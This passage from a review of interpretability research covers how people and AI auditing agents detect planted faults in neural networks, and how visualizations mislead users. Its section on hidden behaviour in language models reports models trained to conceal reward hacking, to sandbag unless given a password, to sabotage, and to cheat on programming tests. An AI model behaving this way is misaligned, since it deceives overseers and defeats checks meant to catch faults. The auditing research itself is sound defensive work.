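Experiments like these are expensive, so most compare only a few kinds of explanation. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) suggest first screening explanations with simulated users, which are machine learning models that receive the same information as a human participant. Researchers train the model on examples with correct answers, then test it on new ones. If it can't find a fault from an explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain enough information for a person to find it.

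The researchers tried this on models that predict income from tables of personal data. In some tables, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless developer might do with missing values. The simulated user had to decide whether a model's training data contained this fault.

The explanations came from three common methods. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs, LIME fits a simple model around one example, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. GAMs are not neural networks, so the study is evidence about explanations more than about network tools. The researchers then gave the same task to 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of information, using static scatter plots of 1,000 records. The workers practised on 15 questions with feedback before answering the 15 that counted.

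| Information | Simulated user, 10 records | Simulated user, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted which two explanations would help people most, but it greatly overestimated how well people would do with them. The SHAP plots contained everything needed for a perfect score, yet people still got about a third of the answers wrong. A simulated user can therefore rule out an uninformative picture with little effort, but it can't establish that people will understand an informative one. Chen and colleagues recommend it only for choosing what to test on people.

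The task was also fairly easy, because the workers knew which fault to look for and had practised finding it. When Kaur and colleagues asked data scientists to suggest faults themselves, only 4 of 11 mentioned the missing values.

### Picking the trigger out of eight

An attribution map can help reveal a fault only if the user has an image that triggers it. If a network labels any photograph with a fork in it "cicada", a developer who has no photographs of forks won't discover this from attribution maps. Feature synthesis methods don't need such a photograph. They generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen class, so a fork in the pictures generated for "cicada" could hint at the fault.

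Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people notice such clues. They planted 12 triggers in ResNet50 by altering a small share of its training images. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face meant to make the network label any photograph "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The pasted pictures worked on at least 92% of test images and the styles on at least 82%, but the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

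Sixteen attribution methods were first tested on images that already contained a pasted trigger, which gave them an advantage. Most still struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using the network.

Then they showed static pictures from nine synthesis methods to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine together. Participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half of the time. Even a score of 50% would overstate how many people recognised the trigger, because some guess correctly. If a share r recognises it and everyone else guesses at random,

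score = r + (1 − r)/8

and a score of 0.5 means that r is only 0.43.

Every method failed on the style triggers. Pictures generated for single units inside the network helped less than pictures generated for the affected class, which matters for tools in which users browse unit by unit. People who saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Real debugging would be harder. The participants saw pictures for a class that the researchers knew to be affected, and they chose from eight options that always included the right answer. A developer would have to search 1,000 classes without such a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations. However, a developer with an interactive tool could test a guess by adding a fork to a few photographs, as Carter and colleagues did with baseballs, while the participants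 could only look at the pictures.

### Practitioners with an interactive tool

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners a working tool and an hour to inspect a classifier for ten bird species. According to the task description, an intern had built the classifier, and the company wanted to know whether it was ready for use.

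The researchers had chosen the training photographs to create specific faults. For example, every gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, so the network misclassified the yellow females. Some faults caused visible errors in the test results, but others, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them, left the predictions correct.

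Users could click any cell in a table of correct and mistaken predictions to see its photographs and their attribution maps. The tool also listed features that the network appeared to use, such as "cactus" or "red crown", based on what paid workers saw in the highlighted areas. A search page showed how the network had classified the images with a given feature.

Participants earned one point for identifying a fault and suggesting a suitable correction, and half a point for identifying the fault alone. They scored 3.5 on average, and some experienced participants reached 7. Balayn and colleagues count two thirds of them as successful. They excluded three experienced participants from their charts who found fewer than two faults, because they judged that these people did not want to look for faults in this way. The average is too high if it also excludes these three.

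The faults that did not reduce accuracy were the hardest to find. Participants concentrated on visible errors and did not think to look for bad reasons behind correct answers until the researchers prompted them, although some found such reasons by accident. After the free exploration, the researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant, so the scores appear to include faults that people explained only after a prompt. This matches the earlier finding that people do better once they know what to look for.

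Some participants also found faults that weren't there. A few formed an idea from a handful of images and did not check it further. One decided the network relied too much on colour for most species, looked at more birds to confirm this, and never searched for anything else. Others assumed whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified photograph must be a good feature.

The tool gave users no direct way to test what caused a classification. A user who suspected the cactus could compare how the network had classified photographs with and without one, but could not remove the cactus from a photograph and run the network again. This comparison is a partial test at best, since the photographs also differ in other ways.

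Unlike the UMLAUT experiment, this study can't show how much the tool contributed, because no participants did the task with ordinary charts or just by looking through the photographs.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used larger versions of this method to test audits of language models. They train a model to behave badly in a specific way, often train it to deny this, and ask an auditor to find out what is wrong. The auditor may be a team of people or another language model acting as an agent.

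In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this aim. Four teams who had not been told of the aim investigated the model, and three discovered it. It is hard to tell from only four teams which kind of access led to success.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to read the model's activations. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the agent won 42% of the time when the findings of many runs were pooled. Under standard settings it won 13% of the time, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the work.

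*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) calls a method black-box if it only sends text to the model and samples text in return, and white-box if it reads or changes the model's activations. Black-box methods include unusual requests, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The paper notes that external auditors generally have only black-box access before a model's release, so it matters in practice whether an auditor needs to look inside the model.

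Some exercises include models without planted faults to test for false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. Black-box access was not enough for the auditors to identify those two. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. An auditor who knew that three of the five were saboteurs would have a one-in-ten chance of guessing all of them correctly. However, the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their aims, so the result doesn't extend to models that do.

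### What access to internals added

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour once through example conversations and once through documents describing the model as behaving that way. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which made 56 models.

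The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since surpassed. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which were also black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In these tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. One version had the target continue plain text, another had it write the user's messages, and a third supplied the first words of its reply. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

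The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering (adding numbers to the model's states, as ConceptViz does) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words). The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change from white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
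|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Some tools helped much more on particular models than on average. On models that had learned opposition to AI regulation from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so access to internals was useful but not necessary.

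An agent can also fail to use the right clue when a tool displays it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often led it to falsely report faults, and the agent wasted time on them. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

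Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes. People showed a similar gap when they used the SHAP plots and the maps of misleading backgrounds. The gap for agents may narrow as they improve, so the ranking of tools could change with a stronger agent.

The results also do not show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, because every target had a planted behaviour and the scoring did not penalise nine wrong guesses out of ten.

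None of the tools let the agent read the training data, so *AuditBench* can't show whether inspecting a model's internals adds anything to reading that data. Sometimes a black-box tool revealed something about the data anyway. One target gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work there, and the agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies. None of the white-box tools revealed this behaviour.

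### How the planting affects the result

The way researchers plant a fault can favour one tool over another. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model from an earlier collection of models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who relied on questions would do badly with such a model, but only because its training had made it worse at conversation. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's activations that make white-box tools look better than they would be on a naturally occurring fault.

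Wang and colleagues trained models to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The researchers had an AI agent audit 163 such models, and each result was scored from 1 to 5. The agent started with ten answers that displayed the bias, which made its task easier than searching without examples.

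The racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. Steering, sparse autoencoder features and a refined version of the logit lens all improved on questioning alone for racial bias, but steering lowered the score for age bias by 0.21. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the patient's sex, age or race in their written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79), so inspecting a model's internals helps most when the model doesn't state its reasons.

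Training also affected what the tools revealed. For racial bias, the refined logit lens showed more relevant words in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge. For one question, it showed "minimal" and "minimizing" next to the patient's race in a more accurate model, but only the race in a less accurate one. For gender bias, the tools revealed less in models that had kept more of their general conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them, but they still make it risky to judge a tool on faults that researchers planted in only one way.

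The table brings together the experiments that report who searched and what they found. Only one of them gave people an interactive visual tool.

| Study | Planted fault | Tool | Users | Comparison | Result | Interactive tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Misleading backgrounds, wrong labels, random weights, unfamiliar breeds | Attribution maps | 54 people | Sound network, but no group without maps | Wrong predictions exposed most faults; mixed ratings for backgrounds | No, static pictures |
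| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Reliance on a meaningless signal | Maps, TCAV scores, training images | 200 people | Predictions only; warned or not | Only warned users of TCAV rejected the faulty network | No, static displays |
| Chen and colleagues | Altered ages in training data | SHAP, GAM, LIME | 80 people and simulated users | Predictions only | People 67% correct with SHAP, 41% with predictions only | No, static plots |
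| Casper and colleagues | 12 image triggers | Nine feature synthesis methods | 1,000 people | Guessing, 12.5% | No single method above 50% | No, static pictures |
| Balayn and colleagues | Bad features in a bird classifier | Linked maps, feature lists and search | 18 practitioners | None | 3.5 points on average; faults behind correct answers often missed | Yes |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Deliberate underperformance | Black-box methods | Auditing team | Three sound models | Black-box access not enough | Not a visual tool |
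| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | Auditing agent | One person with the agent | Two sound models | All three saboteurs found, no false alarms | Not a visual tool |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Black-box and white-box tools | AI agent | Chat only | 35.5% with chat, up to 58.0% with generated prompts; white-box gains on some models | Agent queries, no visual tool |
| Wang and colleagues | Three medical biases | Three white-box tools | AI agent | Questioning only | White-box tools helped with racial bias; steering hurt with age bias | Agent queries, no visual tool |

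## How can the pictures themselves mislead?

Some users in the planted-fault experiments reported faults that weren't there, often after looking at only a few images. Careful users can make the same mistake, because the method that draws a picture can add patterns of its own. A projection can show groups that don't exist, and an attribution map can look sensible for a network that has learned nothing. The texts that most activate a unit can share a theme because of the dataset they came from. Even when the pictures are accurate, a user who looks at enough of them will find some patterns by chance. Interventions are the usual check on all of these problems, but they can create the effect they appear to reveal.

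### Clusters and distances in projections

Many tools draw their projections with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it, at the cost of most other information. t-SNE converts the distance d between points i and j into a similarity:

similarity of j to i = exp(−d²/2σᵢ²) / (sum of the same expression over all other points)

The program chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The program then moves the points around a flat map until their similarities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

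This procedure hides differences in density. If neighbouring points are 1 apart in one cluster and 10 apart in another, the program uses a σ about ten times larger in the looser cluster, so the similarities come out the same and both clusters look equally tight. The plot can also distort distances between clusters. With σ = 1, a point at distance 10 gets a weight of e⁻⁵⁰ and a point at distance 20 gets e⁻²⁰⁰. Both weights are practically zero, so the difference between them barely affects where the program places the points. t-SNE can also show clusters that aren't in the data. At a low perplexity, each point stays close to only a handful of others, and small chance gaps in an even cloud can widen until the cloud looks like separate clumps. UMAP, which starts from a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours, has similar weaknesses.

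Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 visual analytics papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They concluded from earlier experiments that both methods are good for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. For judging distances, density or class separation, they recommend methods such as PCA, which projects the data onto the directions in which it varies most. The reviewed papers mostly used suitable methods to find neighbours, outliers and clusters, but many also used t-SNE and UMAP to judge distances and density. More than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method. The review assessed only whether each method suited its task, so it doesn't show how often an unsuitable method led to a false conclusion.

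Users can check a distance by calculating it from the original activations, as ChannelExplorer does with its table of overlaps. To check a cluster, they can shuffle each unit's activations independently across the photographs and redraw the projection. Shuffling preserves each unit's range of values but destroys any real groups, so if the new projection has equally clear clusters, the method produced them. Drawing a second projection of the same data is a weaker check. Yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections to confirm ideas as well as to find them.

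### Attribution maps of untrained networks

An attribution map should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. These networks had learned no general connection between images and labels, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

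The plain gradient method passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

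Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, still showed the outline of a bird after several groups of layers had been made random. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. To see why the outline survives, suppose that four pixels of a handwritten digit have the values 0, 0.9, 1 and 0, where 0 is background.

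| | Background | Stroke | Stroke | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Pixel × gradient | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pixel × gradient | 0 | −0.9 | 2 | 0 |

If the map ignores signs, as many do, both networks appear to rely on the stroke. The background scores zero whatever the weights are.

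Later work questioned how much these tests prove. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both outline that object. The researchers therefore used images with several objects, and trained one network to name a digit and another to name a shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. It suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could pass because of this added noise, even if it didn't reflect what the trained network had learned.

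Passing the weight test is therefore weak evidence that a map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image network, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that gave each pixel an arbitrary number calculated from the weights would also pass. The test can rule out a map that doesn't depend on the network's weights, but showing that a map is right requires editing the image, for example by removing the source tag from the horse photographs.

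### Units that change their meaning

Tools often label a unit by the examples that activate it most, but those examples depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who saw only one list could have labelled the unit confidently. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

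They also tested whether such patterns reveal anything special about a unit. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 units in the layer.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
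|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real properties of the sentences, since random sentences rarely had them. But random mixtures of units produced them as often as single units did, so finding one for a unit is no evidence that the network uses that unit to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be near one another and therefore to have something in common.

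Some meaning carries over between collections. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. They found such a trend in 27% of word-unit pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. The trend went the same way in both collections for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3.1% expected if the collections were unrelated. But most trends in one collection did not appear in the other.

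Sparse autoencoders should give cleaner labels, but many of their features have the same problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) examined 200 random features from one layer of a Google language model, with their labels from Neuronpedia. For 155 of them, the top texts had no coherent theme. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgement of one autoencoder. More encouragingly, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that labels based on one collection of texts worked about equally well on three varied datasets when the features came from a 70-billion-parameter model. Users can test a label by collecting top examples from a second dataset, preferably one similar to the data they will use the network on.

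### Two hundred units and one lucky pattern

Suppose a user searches 200 units for one that responds to sarcasm. None of them does, but each has a 1% chance of looking convincing by luck. If the units are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

and the expected number is two. This is the same effect that inflates the score of the best of many networks. Interactive tools make much larger searches easy. ConceptViz covers 425,984 features across its 26 layers, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 4,260 false alarms.

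Units in a real network often duplicate one another, so false alarms tend to come in groups. The expected number is still two, but many searches produce none and a few produce several. A user who finds four similar units may mistake a single coincidence for four separate pieces of evidence.

The simplest correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With a limit of 0.005% per unit, the chance of any false alarm among 200 units falls to about 1%. The user will then miss more real but weak patterns, and must also know how many comparisons to count. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comparisons within a view from those between views. Noticing one channel in a heatmap of 50 counts as 50 comparisons, even if the user only glanced at the others.

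In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) compared the insights people reported after exploring data visually with the known truth. They showed that a statistical correction can work about as well as checking the insights on a separate dataset, if it counts all visual comparisons, including those that led to no insight. A tool that applied this correction would have to record what its users looked at and dismissed, which is harder than recording what they reported.

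Showing users how uncertain each pattern is may also help. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) had people explore data by making many comparisons and rewarded them for good decisions. Showing uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than not correcting for multiple comparisons. Both experiments studied data exploration in general, so they don't show how large the effect would be for people inspecting a neural network.

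### Interventions that create their own effect

A user who suspects a false pattern can test it with activation patching, but this can also mislead if the patch changes only part of a state. Researchers often patch a single direction, which is a weighted mixture of the state's numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to patch by training for the desired change in the answer.

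Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a tiny network. It copies its input x into two of its three units, h₁ and h₃, and leaves h₂ at zero:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs, so all the information passes through h₃. Suppose a researcher takes a target run with x = 1 and a source run with x = 5, and patches the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each, and changes the target's state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as in the source run. The researcher would conclude that the patched direction carries the input, but the patch left h₃ unchanged and changed the output by activating h₂, which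 the network never normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go shopping, John gives someone milk, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. They looked for a direction that represents which name comes first. In one feed-forward layer, patching a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later calculations ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect. In the full state after that layer, a learned direction had a large effect with or without the ignored part, and they recommend searching there.

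Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their own paper. They argue that several parts of a model often share a task, so one part that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

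Wu and colleagues also apply the removal test to h₃ in the tiny network. After removing the ignored part of this direction, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which would make even the correct unit count as an illusion. However, they use a shortened vector, and patching a direction requires a vector of length 1. With that length, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. The misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because the output depends on only one combination of the three units, and removing the ignored part of any usable direction leaves that same combination. So although the tiny network shows how a patch can mislead, it can't be used to check whether the removal test detects this.

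The two groups also disagree about what a patch should explain. Wu and colleagues hold that an effect that appears only under patching is still a fact about the network's structure. But a user who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer needs to know what route the information took in the unpatched run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. By this rule, the rest of the GPT-2 layer would push the model about 55 points in the opposite direction (−8 − 46.7). In one of their examples, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, rather than to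 produce the largest possible effect. They recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state. PatchLens copies only whole states, so it avoids this problem.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those in ordinary runs. These differences may be harmless or may activate hidden pathways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, tries to detect misleading patches automatically by flagging any patched activation whose distance from the normal ones exceeds 2, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. Under the library's formula, however, a normal activation with 768 numbers would typically score about √768, or 28, so this limit would flag nearly everything.

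Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to whether a patch worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful patches depended on one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked one of these patches as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. In a task about pronouns, distance to the nearest normal activation scored only 0.21 to 0.46. Their own method holds later units within their normal ranges and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. It scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed single units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it scored just 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

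In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on single units outside their normal ranges, so such failures seem rare in ordinary use, at least among those the method can detect. The figure was about 30% in one grammar task with Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers made DAS search away from the directions that normally carry the information.

### Controls, repeats and line-ups

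| Remedy | What it can expose | What it can miss | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised network | Patterns that come from the input, architecture or method | Wrong pictures that do depend on the weights | Researchers compared the pictures themselves |
| Fresh data | Lucky finds and labels that fit only one dataset | Distortions that occur with any data | Zgraggen and colleagues, in general data exploration |
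| Repeated runs | Patterns that depend on a random seed or a setting | Distortions common to every run | Not tested with users in these studies |
| Correction for comparisons, or uncertainty displays | Lucky finds in a large search | Distortions in each picture | Zgraggen and colleagues; Sarma and colleagues |
| Line-up | Patterns that people also see in chance pictures | Depends on how the chance pictures are made | Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a related blind test |

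A randomised network is the control that takes the least computation, because it needs no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several versions because each tests something different. Randomising one block of layers tests whether a pattern depends on what that block has learned, and a partly trained network can show when the pattern appeared. The paper reports a test of the control on probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a property from a network's activations. Some apparent discoveries disappeared, and the remaining effects became much smaller.

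Repeated runs help most when the method involves chance. t-SNE can arrange the same data differently each time, and *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds can yield very different features. A feature that appears in only one of five autoencoders is a weak basis for a claim about the network. But agreement between runs is limited evidence, because every t-SNE map hides differences in density in the same way.

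A line-up, which statisticians devised for ordinary charts, tests whether a viewer can tell the real picture from decoys that contain no real pattern. The viewer tries to pick it out from among, say, 19 decoys. If nothing distinguishes the real picture, one viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it, and three working independently have a 1 in 8,000 chance of all choosing it. For a projection, shuffled activations would make suitable decoys. The viewers must not have seen the real picture before, so a developer who has already studied it needs a colleague to take the test.

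The BERT experiment was not a full line-up, because the annotators, who were the researchers themselves, judged each set of sentences separately. It still shows how much the choice of decoys matters. The annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets for BERT's units and in 14% of the sets of random sentences, which makes the units look meaningful. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets made from the top sentences for random directions, and the units don't stand out against those.

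## Why do users believe more than a tool has shown?

An accurate visualization can still leave its user with a false belief, because the user has to interpret it. In several studies, people saw something odd in a plot, made up an explanation for it and moved on. Many were confident about plots whose axes they could not describe. Most of these studies used tools for models of tabular data, such as sets of decision trees, so they are only indirect evidence about tools for neural networks.

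### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about problems they often meet at work. The researchers then built six such problems into a study using 1994 US census data and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They watched 11 data scientists explore the data and answer questions about it. Six had GAM plots and five had SHAP plots, the two kinds that helped the online workers most in Chen and colleagues' experiment. All 11 had a printed tutorial.

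The questions directed participants to each problem. For example, the researchers asked how age and income were related. The data contained the same altered ages as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which made the predictions spike at age 38.

| Problem | What participants could notice | Noticed by, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The spike at age 38 | 4 |
| Changes over time | A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
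| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." mean the same thing | 1 |
| Redundant columns | Two columns both record education | 3 |
| Arbitrary grouping | Working hours appear in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Too few examples | Plots of 20 errors are not enough to improve a model | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even under generous scoring that counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. General caution was enough to catch the two problems that most people noticed. Participants caught the other four in only 11 of 44 possible cases. They were still fairly confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

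Some participants saw the spike and explained it away. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, saw that the result agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered ages as the plot, so the agreement was no evidence that the data were sound. Several participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. Two, by contrast, made little use of their tool because they found its explanations unclear.

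Nobody did the task without a tool, so these observations can't show whether the plots made people less careful or just failed to help.

### What the axes meant

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using static pictures of the same plots. One axis of every plot showed a score for an input's contribution to the prediction. For plots of a single prediction, 5.6% of respondents described this axis accurately, and 1.9% did for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand it at all, and often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the correct answer. Even so, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for real use.

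Roughly half of the respondents saw sabotaged plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the plots affected them. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. One of them found that the plots made "actual sense" because the person in question was married, white and college-educated and worked full-time. Among those who saw the correct plots, one respondent reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit.

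Users can easily make up such stories because almost any input could plausibly affect income, and they can do the same with many pictures of neural networks. A user can think of a reason why a classifier might use a dog's ears, its legs or the grass around it, so a map that highlights any of these will seem sensible.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Every participant in the 2020 study had explanation tools. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 119 practitioners, who answered five multiple-choice questions about similar income data. This time a control group had a model and a programming notebook but no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static plots from a GAM or SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which show similar plots and let users edit a person's data to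 see how the prediction changes.

| Group | People | Minutes | Mental effort, 1–7 | Hints used, of 5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| GAM plots | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

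All four groups with tools were significantly faster and less accurate than the control group. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention, so they stop at the first answer that seems good enough. In their account, the static plots made some answers look obvious, while the interactive tools were so tiring that people made quick judgements.

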